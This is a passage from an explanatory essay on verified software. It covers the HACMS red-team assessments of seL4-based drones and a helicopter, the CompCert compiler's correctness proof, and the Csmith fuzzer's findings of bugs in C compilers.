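The difference between the first two rows matters for the programme's best-known claim, that attackers inside the camera's partition were "mathematically guaranteed to get stuck". Quanta Magazine's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* reported this, and DARPA makes the same claim. But the partition was a Linux guest, which needs hypervisor support, and nobody had proved the integrity theorem for that configuration. The helicopter's original mission computer had an x86 processor. If Boeing kept it, the kernel on board had even less proof behind it, because the developers' 2018 list of current proofs covered only Arm. All these versions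 shared the kernel's basic design, so the ARMv7 theorems were still a good reason to expect isolation, but they didn't guarantee it for either aircraft.

An attacker who took over the weak network component could change or inject data packets, but the aircraft encrypted and authenticated its commands, so the crypto component should have rejected false ones. That protection depended on the cryptography being correct, which the team had only assumed.

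The developers of seL4 acknowledged that the argument connecting all these pieces was informal, but thought a theorem about a whole system was feasible with more work. Their method suits properties that the architecture alone can enforce, and helps less when a property depends on the behaviour of many trusted components or very large ones.

### What the red team tried

| Assessment | Aircraft | Access | Time | Goal | Result |
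|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, early 2013 | Both, unmodified | Vehicles, source code, documents | Six weeks | Find vulnerabilities | Took control of both |
| After Phase 1, about January 2014 | Quadcopter without seL4 | Source code, documents, radio | Six weeks | Disrupt it wirelessly | Failed |
| After Phase 2, summer 2015 | Both, with seL4 | As before, then root access to the Linux partition | Six weeks | Break in remotely; break out of the partition | Failed at both |
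| After Phase 3, 2017 | Both, with seL4 | Remote attacks and compromised parts on board | Not reported | Find remaining vulnerabilities | Isolation held, but other faults remained |
| DEF CON, August 2021 | Quadcopter with seL4 | Control of the camera software | One convention | Take over the quadcopter | Failed |

The Phase 1 quadcopter did not use seL4. It had a single small processor, and Trustworthy Systems' timeline shows that it flew with eChronos, an operating system for microcontrollers that lack memory protection. Fisher and colleagues also mention FreeRTOS, an open-source system, which the developers used earlier in the phase. The isolation theorems for seL4 therefore can't explain why the red team failed to get in.

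The team had rewritten much of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, for a total of about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. They proved that the software was memory safe, that it would drop any malformed or unauthenticated message, and that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that arrived. The red team knew all this and had the source code, but could not disrupt the quadcopter by radio. A penetration tester at DARPA called it probably "the most secure UAV on the planet". The rebuilt quadcopter was also simpler than the original, with only about 80% of the satellite waypoint navigation in place.

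For Phase 2, the researchers added a second processor to make the quadcopter more like the helicopter, and ran seL4 on it. They also added a Linux partition with camera software, because real aircraft contain code that is impractical to verify. The red team again failed to get in remotely. The programme then gave the team root access to the Linux partition on both aircraft, so it could run any code there with full administrator rights, to simulate an attack that had already succeeded against the camera.

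In a talk for Big Think, Kathleen Fisher, the programme's founding manager, said the attackers were to interfere with the helicopter however they could, including by corrupting its messages to the ground station. They could destroy the camera software but could not escape the partition. They also attacked the quadcopter from inside in flight, and only the camera stopped working. Fisher told Quanta Magazine that the result was "consistent with the theorem, but it's good to check".

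Testing was worthwhile because the attackers could have found a flaw that the theorem didn't cover, such as a configuration error, a badly designed connection between components or a wrong assumption about the hardware. seL4's developers value the test for the same reason. The results are negative and come from one team with limited time, but the test was demanding because the team had the source code and started with access to the camera software. Real attackers rarely have the source code and would first have had to break into the camera software.

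Popular accounts often say that hackers had "six weeks" with the helicopter. Fisher and colleagues give this figure for three assessments, of which Phase 2, in the summer of 2015, fits these accounts. DARPA describes six weeks of failed attacks on the modified helicopter, followed by a separate test with access to the partition, and the U.S. Army's *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* gives the same order. Fisher and colleagues place both tasks in one six-week assessment. Their account is probably more reliable, because it is more detailed and they ran the programme. In either version, the first rebuilt aircraft to survive six weeks was the quadcopter without seL4.

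### The flight in February 2017

In February 2017, the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Mesa, Arizona, and flew a course around nearby hills without a pilot touching the controls. During the flight, the red team's malware attacked the mission computer from two places.

One attack used a compromised device plugged into the USB socket where the helicopter normally stores its flight data. Nextgov's *How Do You Protect a Helicopter From a Hacker?* (2017) quotes Jason Graham, who led the helicopter's software work at Boeing, describing the scenario, in which a "malicious maintainer" walks up to the aircraft before launch and plugs something in. In the original software, a virus on the device spread from the data recorder to the camera controls and made the camera fold away. The crew would have had to abandon any mission in which the helicopter used the camera to guide itself, for example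 to circle a point on the ground. In the rebuilt version, the virus could not get beyond the recorder's partition.

The other attack simulated a supplier who delivers camera software containing malware. The malware was designed to change the helicopter's waypoints and send it into airspace the testers had declared off limits for the exercise, but this attack also failed.

The two test pilots faced less risk than DARPA implies when it cites its willingness to risk their lives on this flight as a sign of great confidence, because a safety pilot could switch off the autonomous system and fly by hand. The flight also tested only the attacks the red team had prepared for it, so the six weeks in 2015 were a harder test for new weaknesses. The flight did show that the protections worked on a real aircraft in the air and that the new software was fast enough to fly it. Even in the 2015 flight tests,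 the safety pilot had noticed no difference in handling.

### An open invitation at DEF CON

HACMS ended in April 2017, but DARPA took the quadcopter to DEF CON, a large hacker convention in Las Vegas, on 6 August 2021 and invited anyone to attack it. Air Force Magazine's *DARPA Drone Cybersecurity Software Foils Hackers in Demo* reports that participants could do whatever they liked with the camera software, even crash its virtual machine, which the ground station could restart remotely. Nobody took over the quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021), a leader of the seL4 project, announced on its mailing list that the kernel had defeated the hackers "comprehensively".

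The event adds little to the earlier tests. Its new participants may have had ideas that the red team missed, but they had far less time than the red team, and neither account includes how many took part or how hard they tried. Flight rules also required the organisers to disable the quadcopter's ability to fly, so nobody could test whether an attack would disturb it in the air.

### What still didn't work

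In its final report, Draper Laboratory called the rebuilt vehicles "resilient against most forms of attack to a degree rarely seen", even among hardened systems already in service. The red team found no memory corruption, faulty arithmetic or break in isolation in the formally verified components it assessed in the last phase. Cofer and colleagues quote Draper's verdict and write that the assessments found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft.

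Draper Laboratory reported that for nearly every critical weakness in the communications security of the original vehicles, the red team found a corresponding critical vulnerability in the newly built ones. Cofer and colleagues don't quote this finding. Draper didn't blame the tools, because their developers had never claimed to offer proven cryptographic protection and the programme had decided early on to exclude many aspects of communications security. The two accounts are therefore easiest to reconcile if Cofer and colleagues counted only vulnerabilities within the programme's scope, though an attacker could also exploit those outside it.

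The red team had already found one such weakness in an early version of the quadcopter's communication software, which was vulnerable to replay attacks. In a replay attack, someone records a genuine message and resends it later. The copy is well formed and carries valid authentication, so a receiver that checks only for these will accept it. People noticed the problem while preparing to model the software, and Draper Laboratory then showed that its automatic tools could also find it.

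Other problems came from specifications that didn't match what people wanted. One of the aircraft could violate its geofence, a monitor that should override all other software to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area. Fisher and colleagues write that the researchers had proved the helicopter's geofencing software functionally correct. Draper Laboratory doesn't say which aircraft had the fault, but it lists the fault as a weakness in the specification, which a correct proof can't prevent. The red team could also make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its developers had used a poor model of how quickly it could slow down.

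The report also warns that engineers without training in formal methods could misuse the tools. They could believe they had guarantees the tools didn't provide, and build an insecure system as a result.

The testers' failure to break isolation is more informative because they found critical faults elsewhere in the finished vehicles, which makes lack of skill an unlikely explanation.

Press reports simplified the results. The Washington Times (2014) announced a "hack-proof drone" after Phase 1, although the article also quoted Fisher's narrower claim that the software was invulnerable to "large classes of attack". Quanta Magazine described key parts of the helicopter's computer system as "unhackable with existing technology", and Air Force Magazine called the quadcopter "unhackable". Some people in the programme made similar claims. In August 2017, a month before Draper Laboratory's report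 came out, McKenna quoted Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins as saying that the team had proofs that its systems contained no vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit. By 2021, the DEF CON listing for a talk about the project described the software only as "provably secure against many classes of cyber attack", which is close to what the red team found.

### Valid commands that do harm

The decision to trust every authorised command has since drawn criticism. Amorim, Taylor and colleagues (2025) point out in *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* that a disgruntled employee at the ground station could destroy a HACMS aircraft with messages that pass every check. They call these stealthy attacks and give examples from two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4.

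ArduPilot's documentation requires that the aircraft not be climbing when it opens its parachute. Other researchers showed that the software didn't enforce this, so an attacker could open the parachute during a climb. In PX4, a pitch rate of 221 degrees per second can crash the aircraft if two other settings are high. The default limit is 220, but a valid command can raise it to as much as 1,800. An attacker could therefore cause a crash by changing several settings in turn, each to a permitted value.

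Amorim and colleagues propose a runtime monitor that checks each command against rules about order, values and the state of the aircraft before the autopilot receives it. An attacker who took over the drone's network software could bypass such a monitor, so the team uses seL4 to isolate that software from both the monitor and the autopilot. They built the system for the simulators of both autopilots.

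The HACMS team would have objected to some of these rules, since a military operator might have a good reason to give a command that looks dangerous. But the team had accepted the principle behind them by Phase 3, when it added the geofence. A geofence can override commands from the ground station, and someone has to decide in advance where the aircraft may go.

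## What was proved about the CompCert compiler

A proof about source code may not hold for the compiled program if the compiler changes what the code does. The repaired version of `store` rejects messages of 24 bytes or more. If the compiler translated `n >= 24` as `n > 24`, the running program could overflow again, even though the proof about the C code would still be valid. A wrong-code bug, or miscompilation, is a compiler fault that silently changes the behavior of a correct program.

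Compilers have long had such bugs. CompCert's user manual cites a 1995 report in which the makers of the Nullstone test suite found integer division faults in 12 of 20 commercial compilers. Developers of safety-critical software sometimes respond by turning off the compiler's optimizations and reviewing the assembly code by hand. In *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, Leroy objected that these measures take a lot of work, slow programs down and still don't fully solve the problem, so he proved CompCert correct instead.

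### What the compiled program must preserve

The theorem compares the observable behaviour of the source and compiled programs. It can't require them to match in every internal detail, because the source program has no registers or machine instructions. Observable behaviour consists of whether a run terminates, continues forever or "goes wrong", and an ordered trace of its system calls, other input and output, and accesses to variables marked `volatile`, which programs use to communicate with devices. The trace doesn't include running time or memory use.

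A program goes wrong when it performs an operation with undefined behaviour, for which the C standard sets no requirements. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour in the 1999 standard, such as following a null pointer. Writing to position 24 of a 24-byte buffer is also undefined, because the buffer's positions run from 0 to 23.

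Let S be the source program and T the compiled one, and let S ⇓ B mean that S can run with behaviour B. S is safe if none of its possible behaviours goes wrong. The semantic preservation theorem then reads:

> If Comp(S) = OK(T) and S is safe, then for all B: T ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

If the compiler produces a program without reporting an error, and the source has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program does only what the source allows. This is refinement, as in the seL4 proof.

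The implication goes only one way because C leaves some choices to the compiler. In `f() + g()`, either function may run first. If `f` prints "a" and `g` prints "b", the source allows both "ab" and "ba", but the compiled program needs to print only one of them. A compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so ordinary testing has to show that CompCert accepts useful programs.

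The safety condition means that CompCert doesn't repair buffer overflows. If the faulty `store` receives a 24-byte message, its behaviour is undefined and the theorem no longer applies from that point on. Even a correct compiler can make such mistakes worse. Yang and colleagues describe a case from Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. A routine change to its source made the program shift a 32-bit number by 32 places. The result of such a shift is undefined, so the compiler legitimately replaced a security check with an instruction that does nothing.

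The project has since proved a slightly stronger result, which also covers programs that go wrong by performing an undefined operation. According to CompCert's *Module Complements*, part of the machine-checked proof, each behaviour of the assembly program either equals a behaviour of the source or "improves upon" one that goes wrong. In the second case, the compiled program must do what the source did before the undefined operation, but can do anything afterwards.

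Someone therefore has to show separately, by static analysis or proof, that the source has no undefined behaviour. If they also prove that every behaviour of S meets some specification, every behaviour of T meets it too, because T's behaviours are all among S's. This works only for specifications of observable behaviour, which doesn't include running time. Even if a cryptographic routine is written to take the same time for every key, the theorem allows the compiler to produce code whose running time reveals the key.

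### Fifteen passes

CompCert translates C into assembly in 15 passes, using 8 intermediate languages. The early passes simplify C's expressions and loops. Most optimizations work on a language called RTL, which represents a function as a graph of simple instructions with an unlimited supply of temporary variables. Later passes assign these temporaries to the processor's registers, lay out the function's memory and select the final instructions. Leroy called CompCert "unremarkable" as compiler technology and compared its methods to those in textbooks from the early 1990s. Its new features were a formal semantics for every language, which defines mathematically how programs in that language run, and a proof for every pass.

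The proofs of the passes combine easily. Suppose one pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the next turns I into T. If S is safe, the first proof shows that every behaviour of I is also a behaviour of S, so I is safe too. The second proof then shows that every behaviour of T is a behaviour of I, and so also of S. Developers can therefore add an optimization by proving only the new pass correct.

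For a single pass, the standard method is a simulation proof. Like the seL4 proof, it relies on a relation between states, here written *s* ~ *u* for a state *s* of the original program and a matching state *u* of the transformed one. In the simplest case, each step of the original corresponds to exactly one step of the transformed program:

```
original       s  ---- e ---->  s'
               |                |
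               ~                ~
               |                |
transformed    u  ---- e ---->  u'
```

> For all *s*, *s*′ and *u*, if *s* ~ *u* and the original program can go from *s* to *s*′ with event *e*, then the transformed program can go from *u*, with the same event *e*, to some *u*′ such that *s*′ ~ *u*′.

The event is whatever the step adds to the trace, usually nothing. If the initial states match, and matching final states have the same exit code, then by induction the transformed program can reproduce every run of the original that doesn't go wrong.

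This is a forward simulation because it starts from a step of the source program, whereas the seL4 refinement proof starts from a step of the more detailed program. The forward direction is usually easier for a compiler. One C expression may become a dozen instructions, and after the fifth, the compiled program is in a state that matches no state of the source program. A forward proof only has to show that the dozen instructions together have the right effect.

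But a forward simulation shows only that T can do what S does, and T might also do other things. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, Leroy (2009) rules this out by proving that the assembly language is deterministic. Assembly programs have a single thread, and he assumes that a program's earlier outputs determine the inputs it receives, so T has exactly one behaviour. If S is safe and has behaviour B, then by the forward simulation T also has behaviour B. Since T has no other behaviour, S allows everything T does.

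The argument works only if the source language is deterministic too, because T can't print both "ab" and "ba". The 2009 proof started from Clight, a subset of C whose expressions have no side effects, so their order of evaluation makes no difference. Unverified code first rewrote any expressions that had side effects. Since 2010, the verified part of the compiler has accepted such expressions directly, and the proof includes an extra step to show that the compiler chooses an evaluation order that C allows.

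Proofs for passes that delete instructions need another condition. If a step of the original program can correspond to no step of the transformed one, the original could run forever while the transformed program took no steps, and every pair of states would still match. To rule this out, the prover has to define a measure that decreases with each deleted step and can't decrease forever.

### Constant propagation as an example

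Constant propagation replaces calculations whose result the compiler can work out in advance. Here it is applied to five instructions, where `read` gets a number from outside the program:

```
   original        known before it     optimized
1  a = 6           nothing             a = 6
2  b = read()      a = 6               b = read()
3  c = a * 4       a = 6               c = 24
4  d = b + c       a = 6, c = 24       d = b + 24
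5  return d        a = 6, c = 24       return d
```

The compiler first analyses the function and records which temporaries have a known value at each point in the code. The result of a call is unknown, so `b` never gets an entry. The compiler then rewrites instructions 3 and 4 using these records. It doesn't add or remove instructions, so each step of the original corresponds to one step of the optimized program.

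Two states match if both programs are at the same instruction, with the same memory and the same values in their temporaries, and if those values agree with the analysis. At instruction 3, the analysis has recorded that `a` is 6, and because the states match, `a` is 6 in both programs. The original multiplies it by 4 and gets 24, and the optimized program loads 24 directly. Both now have 24 in `c`, which agrees with the analysis, so the new states match. At instruction 2, both programs make the same call and receive the same number. The analysis recorded no value for `b`, so any number agrees with it.

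Leroy's proof goes through each kind of RTL instruction in this way, rather than the instructions of one program, so it covers every program the compiler processes. It would also expose a careless optimization. If a developer extended the analysis to remember constants stored in memory but forgot that a write through a pointer can change them, the case for memory writes would be impossible to prove. The 2009 version avoided this problem by treating everything it loaded from memory as unknown.

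Leroy proved that the analysis is correct, but not that it finds every constant. If the analysis can't find a solution within a fixed number of rounds, the compiler treats all values as unknown, which is always correct but turns the optimization off.

Some optimizations that look hard to verify have simple proofs. Function inlining, which replaces a call with the body of the function, considerably changes a program's structure. Leroy wrote in a reply to the compiler researcher John Regehr that manipulating the graphs was painful to formalize, but that the right invariant, "once written down properly", showed inlining correct once and for all.

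### Checking the answer instead of proving the method

Register allocation assigns temporaries to the processor's few registers. Two temporaries can share a register only if the program never needs both values at the same time. Compilers often treat this as a graph-colouring problem. Each temporary is a node, an edge connects any two that can't share, and the colours are the registers (or places in memory, when the registers run out).

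Finding a good colouring is hard, and practical algorithms rely on elaborate heuristics. Leroy wrote one of these algorithms in ordinary Caml code without proving anything about it. After each run, a small verified checker checks that the two ends of every edge have different colours. It also checks that integers and floating-point numbers are in the right kind of register. Suppose `a` conflicts with `b`, and `b` with `c`. If the algorithm puts `a` and `c` in register 3 and `b` in register 4, the checker only has to check two edges, however the algorithm arrived at this answer.

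The same method works for a whole pass. Let Validate be the checker, and let S ≈ T mean that T preserves the behaviour of S. The only thing to prove about Validate is:

> For all S and T: if Validate(S, T) = true, then S ≈ T.

The compiler then runs the unverified code, passes the result to Validate and reports an error if the answer is false. The combination satisfies the same theorem as a fully verified pass. A bug in the unverified code can make compilation fail, but it can't make the compiler accept a wrong result. Developers can replace the unverified code with a better heuristic without changing the proof.

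Using a checker saves work only if it is simpler than the code it checks. Leroy found checkers most useful for advanced optimizations and less so for plain translation passes, which he proved directly. A checker for a whole pass has to reject some correct translations, because no algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave alike.

The proof also has a small theoretical gap. As Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) point out in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, it treats the unverified code as a mathematical function, which always returns the same output for the same input. Code with internal state might not, which could in principle invalidate the reasoning around it. Monniaux and Boulmé found no bug in CompCert caused by this.

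### What is inside the proof

The theorem covers the compilation steps from a typed syntax tree of the C program to a syntax tree of the assembly program. A syntax tree is a data structure that represents a program's parts rather than its text. Around 2011, all the steps before and after these were unverified, and the random tester Csmith found wrong-code bugs there. The table compares CompCert at that time with version 3.17, released in February 2026.

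| Stage | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing, such as expanding macros | Outside | Outside |
| Parsing | Outside | Inside since 2014, except for a helper that recognizes type names |
| Elaboration, which adds types and simplifies the code | Outside | Outside, but a verified type checker has checked the result since 2015 |
| Translation and optimization | Inside | Inside |
| Combining separately compiled files | Outside | Inside since 2016, for an idealized linker |
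| Expanding and printing assembly instructions | Outside | Outside |
| The actual assembler and linker | Outside | Outside |

CompCert's project news also lists a full formalization of floating-point arithmetic in 2012 and the verified compilation of bit fields in 2021. By the manual's estimate, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms now have proofs, including all optimizations. The development has grown accordingly. The 2009 version had 42,000 lines in the proof assistant, about three quarters of them proof, and took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which translates the verified core of version 3.17 into another proof assistant, reports 149,038 lines in that core.

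Some stages stayed outside the proof because nobody had a precise specification for them. Parsing was one example. Leroy asked in 2009 what a program's text could mean, other than the meaning of the tree that the parser builds from it. The later proof shows that the parser follows a formal grammar. Some simplifications remain unverified, but according to CompCert's website, users can have the compiler print the simplified C program, then inspect it or run their verification tools on it. Users can also avoid unverified features altogether. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) reports that the developers of a safety system for nuclear plants do this.

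At the compiler's output end, the proof's model of memory differs from a real processor's memory. CompCert's proof treats memory as a set of separate blocks, so a pointer consists of a block and a position within it, while a real processor has one long row of addresses. Reserving memory for a function call creates a new block in the model but only moves a pointer on the processor, and unverified code converts the first operation into the second. The model also assumes unlimited memory, so the theorem doesn't exclude a crash when a real program runs out.

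AbsInt, which sells CompCert, offers a tool called Valex that compares the finished executable with the compiler's assembly code for some processors. A research version of CompCert, CompCertELF, includes a verified assembler for x86. Neither extends the theorem for the standard compiler.

The trusted computing base also includes the proof assistant Rocq, the tools that turn Rocq code into a running compiler, and the formal definitions of C and assembly. Leroy worried least about Rocq. He considered the definitions perhaps the most delicate part, because it is hard to ensure they match the language standards and common programming practice. He suggested checking them through expert review, testing, and proofs that connect them to independently developed definitions. Two verified projects may also define C differently. Monniaux and Boulmé quote Gernot Heiser's explanation that seL4 doesn't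 rely on CompCert because the two projects' proofs use different logics and his team couldn't be certain that they made the same assumptions about C. The seL4 project instead checks the output of GCC, an unverified compiler.

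## What random testing found in CompCert and other compilers

Compiling a C program and running the result tests every stage of the compiler, including those outside Leroy's proof. Xuejun Yang, Yang Chen, Eric Eide and John Regehr at the University of Utah built Csmith, a fuzzer that generates random C programs for this kind of test. Over three years, they used it on CompCert and ten other compilers.

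### Programs with only one correct output

Wrong-code bugs are harder to detect than compiler crashes, because the compiled program usually runs and prints something, and nobody knows in advance what a random program should print. Yang and colleagues therefore compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs, since any difference meant that at least one compiler was wrong.

This reasoning fails if the C standard permits more than one output, as it does when `f` and `g` both print something in `f() + g()`. Csmith's programs therefore have to avoid all 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and can't depend on any of the 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the standard leaves the compiler a choice. Very simple programs could meet these conditions, but they would test little of the compiler. Most of the complexity in Csmith's 40,000 lines comes from making the programs varied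 and safe.

Csmith builds a program as follows:

1. It creates some random data types and starts a function that `main` will call.
2. At each point in the function, it picks a construct from a grammar of C, such as an assignment or a loop. A table sets the probability of each construct, and a filter rejects any that would be illegal there, such as a `continue` outside a loop.
3. If the construct needs a variable or another function, Csmith picks an existing one or creates a new one. It fills in the parts of the construct, such as the body of a loop, in the same way.
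4. It works out what each pointer may now point to and which variables the new code may read or write.
5. It uses this information to check the new code, and discards it if it could be unsafe.
6. When the functions are complete, it adds `main`, which calls the first function, computes a checksum from the final values of the global variables and prints it.

If Csmith has written `p +` and then picks a call to a function that may change `p`, the sum would depend on whether the program reads `p` before or after the call, so Csmith discards the call and tries something else. Loops are harder to check because code at the end of a loop can affect code at the start. If the loop body writes through a pointer and later sets that pointer to null, the first iteration is safe but the second writes through a null pointer. Csmith therefore analyses the program again whenever it completes a loop, and deletes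 statements from the end of the loop until the program is safe.

Some hazards depend on values that Csmith can't predict, such as whether an addition will overflow. For these, it adds checks that run as part of the generated program. Here is a much shorter program in the same style:

```c
int g = 7;
int a[4] = {1, 2, 3, 4};

int f(int x) {
    a[x % 4u] = safe_add(g, x);
    return a[1];
}

int main(void) {
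    g = f(g);
    printf("%d\n", g + a[0] + a[1] + a[2] + a[3]);
    return 0;
}
```

The function `safe_add` returns the ordinary sum unless it would overflow, in which case it returns some harmless value. The remainder operation `% 4u` keeps the array index between 0 and 3. Since `x` is 7, the program stores 14 at position 3, and `f` returns the 2 at position 1. The program then prints 2 + 1 + 2 + 3 + 14 = 22. (Csmith uses a proper checksum instead of a sum.)

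Suppose a faulty compiler stores the 14 at position 1, so its version of the program prints 36. If the versions from two other compilers print 22, the testers suspect the compiler in the minority.

The vote would select the wrong output if most of the compilers made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output, and they suspect this is because compilers represent programs internally in such different ways. The checksum also misses any error that leaves the global variables correct when the program ends.

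Once the testers find a disagreement, they have to turn it into a usable bug report. Csmith exposed the most distinct crashes with programs of about 81 kilobytes, but compiler developers ignore reports based on large random programs, so the testers have to shorten the program to a few lines that still trigger the bug, without introducing undefined behaviour. In 2011, they did much of this by hand. Regehr later described shortening programs with a tool called C-Reduce and then checking the result against the C standard. If the program is invalid, the bug is in Csmith. This happens sometimes, but compiler bugs are far more common, because Csmith is much smaller than any real compiler.

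One of the short programs that came out of this process was a function that the version of GCC in Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 miscompiled:

```c
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

The function should return 0, since 1 is not greater than 255, but the compiled version returned 1 at every optimization setting. A compiler would get this answer if it treated `y` as signed, because the eight bits that represent 255 in an unsigned character represent −1 in a signed one. Ubuntu's version of GCC contained many modifications, and the original didn't have this bug.

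### More than 325 bugs in 11 compilers

Five of the 11 compilers were open source, including GCC and LLVM, five were commercial, and the other was CompCert. All 11 crashed on valid programs and silently miscompiled some. Each commercial compiler did both within a few hours of testing.

Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. These totals don't show which compilers were worst, because the researchers spent most of their effort on GCC and LLVM, whose developers fixed bugs quickly. Those fixes helped the testing, since a common bug can hide a rare one. Commercial vendors were less receptive to bug reports, so the researchers sent only a few to each. *Random Testing of Open Source C Compilers* (Yang, 2014) gives a total of 461 bugs by the end of the project.

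| Part of the compiler | Bugs in GCC | Bugs in LLVM |
|---|---|---|
| Front end, which reads and checks the source | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end, which does most of the optimization | 49 | 75 |
| Back end, which produces code for a particular processor | 17 | 74 |
| Unclassified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

Of these 281 bugs, 95 made the compiler produce wrong code and the rest made it crash. The middle end had the most bugs in both GCC and LLVM, partly because Csmith's designers targeted it. All of Csmith's programs get through the parser and type checker, and the designers tuned some 80 probabilities by hand so that the programs would exercise the optimizer. Turning the optimizer off, as some developers of safety-critical software do, would not have avoided every bug, since four in GCC and 19 in LLVM appeared even at the lowest optimization setting.

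The most common cause of the wrong-code bugs was a faulty check on whether an optimization was safe. For example, a compiler can simplify "`x` equals 0 or `x` is less than 5" to "`x` is less than 5", because 0 is less than 5. LLVM checked that the first constant was smaller than the second before making this simplification, but it compared them as unsigned numbers. It therefore treated the −3 in "`x` equals 0 or `x` is less than −3" as 4,294,967,293 and dropped the test for 0, so the compiled program gave the wrong answer whenever `x` was 0. In CompCert, the proof for this optimization would have failed for constants such as 0 and −3.

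Some of the bugs that random programs exposed also affected real software, though most may rarely have done so. In at least eight cases, application developers independently ran into a wrong-code bug that the Utah group had already reported. GCC's developers gave 25 of the bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release until someone fixes the problem.

The compilers' own test suites had missed these bugs even though they already ran about three quarters of the lines of code in GCC and in Clang, LLVM's C compiler. Adding 10,000 Csmith programs raised that share by less than half a percentage point, so the new programs mostly ran the same lines as the old tests, but in new combinations and with new values.

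Finding the bugs was fairly cheap, at an average of less than $1,000 each by the group's estimate, including salaries and machines. In *200 Compiler Bugs*, Regehr estimated that the first 200 took about two years and perhaps three person-years of work. Compiler bugs have continued to turn up since then. *A Systematic Impact Study for Fuzzer-Found Compiler Bugs* (2019) estimates that developers fix hundreds of bugs in GCC and LLVM every month, and a project at RISE, an industry group for RISC-V software, has found 99 bugs in GCC by continuously compiling random C programs.

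### The bugs in CompCert

The Utah group began testing CompCert in 2010 with version 1.6, on a PlayStation with a PowerPC processor. When version 1.8 added support for x86, the group tested it on ordinary computers too. The first wrong-code bug it found was in the translation of this function:

```c
int bar(unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is 0 if `x` is 0, and 1 otherwise. Since −1 is less than both values, the function should always return 1, but the version CompCert compiled returned 0. The comparison should be signed because `&&` produces a signed integer in C. An unsigned comparison would treat −1 as 4,294,967,295 and give 0.

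This bug and five others like it were in CompCert's unverified front end. Partly because of these reports, Leroy extended the verified part of the compiler to cover C's implicit conversions between integer types, which are easy to get wrong.

Yang also mentions a wrong-code bug, not described in the 2011 paper, that involved `volatile` variables. It was probably outside the proof as well. Leroy's *Updates for release 1.7* (2010) explains that CompCert replaced accesses to such variables with function calls while translating C to Clight, a step that was still unverified.

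Two more bugs had a different cause. They made CompCert produce PowerPC instructions like this one, which reserves memory on the stack for a function call:

```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

The instruction should lower the stack pointer, `r1`, by 44,432 bytes. But PowerPC instructions of this kind hold the number in a 16-bit field, which only allows values from −32,768 to 32,767, so the instruction can't be encoded. CompCert's formal definition of PowerPC assembly had no such limit and treated the instruction as lowering the pointer by the right amount, so the proof was valid even though no processor could run the result.

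The developers had left out the limit because they assumed that the assembler would catch numbers that were too large. It did, so users would have received an error message rather than a faulty program. An assembler that simply kept the lowest 16 bits would have turned −44,432 into 21,104 and moved the stack pointer in the wrong direction. The definition of assembly is one of the parts that Leroy had considered most delicate. (Yang's later account is slightly different. It also has two assembler failures, but attributes only one of them to this field.)

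Csmith also made CompCert crash a handful of times. These crashes are consistent with the theorem, which applies only when the compiler produces a program.

By early 2011, the researchers could no longer find any wrong-code bugs in the development version of CompCert, despite spending about six CPU-years searching. It was the only compiler they had tested that reached this point. The search probably covered millions of programs, because they once ran a million programs through 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, at five optimization settings each, in at most 2.3 CPU-years (a week and a half on 20 four-core machines). LLVM 2.8, the newest LLVM version in that experiment, still produced wrong code for about two programs in a million, even after dozens of fixes prompted by Csmith. Regehr later tested newer versions of CompCert and again found no wrong-code bugs.

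Summaries of the study often leave out the earlier bugs. AziziSearch's *Compiler correctness*, an encyclopedia article, describes CompCert as "the only compiler for which no wrong-code bugs were found". That is true only of the development version in early 2011. Csmith had found at least six wrong-code bugs in earlier versions. Csmith's developers wrote that every compiler they tested, including CompCert, had silently generated wrong code.

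### Proved and unproved parts under the same fuzzer

GCC and CompCert differ in many ways besides the proof, including size, age and number of developers. Comparing CompCert's verified and unverified parts removes many of these differences, because the same small project produced both and the same fuzzer tested them at the same time.

| Part of CompCert in 2010 | Relation to the proof | What Csmith found |
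|---|---|---|
| Front end | Outside | Six wrong-code bugs |
| Handling of `volatile` | Probably outside | One wrong-code bug |
| Definition of PowerPC assembly | The proof relied on it | A missing limit, which led to code that the assembler rejected |
| Optimizations | Inside | No wrong-code bugs |

Csmith found the reverse pattern in GCC, where at least 49 of the 79 bugs were in the middle end and none were in the front end. Csmith was therefore most likely to find bugs in an optimizer, but it found none in CompCert's. Yang and colleagues saw this as strong support for developing optimizations together with machine-checked proofs.

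The comparison is not a controlled experiment, because the two parts do different jobs. Campbell (2012), in *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, notes that the unverified parser was "not a trivial piece of code". Besides parsing, it worked out the types of expressions and rewrote C features that the verified part didn't support. Much of this code was also new. Leroy replaced the old front end in version 1.7, at the end of March 2010, and two weeks later his *Update for 1.7.1* (2010) listed five bug fixes in the replacement, including a missing type conversion and a mistake in handling `&&` and `||`. GCC's front end had been heavily used for decades by then, which may be why Csmith found nothing in it.

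The code's age can't explain the whole pattern, though. CompCert's optimizer was also only a few years old and had far fewer users than GCC's, so use alone is unlikely to have removed its bugs. The numbers are small, but the bugs were where one would expect them given the theorem. The missing limit in the PowerPC definition also fits this pattern, since the theorem depends on that definition being correct.

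Yang and colleagues concluded that verification complements testing but does not replace it. They noted that nobody could yet explain well which tests, and how many, a proof like CompCert's or seL4's makes unnecessary.

### What Csmith left untested

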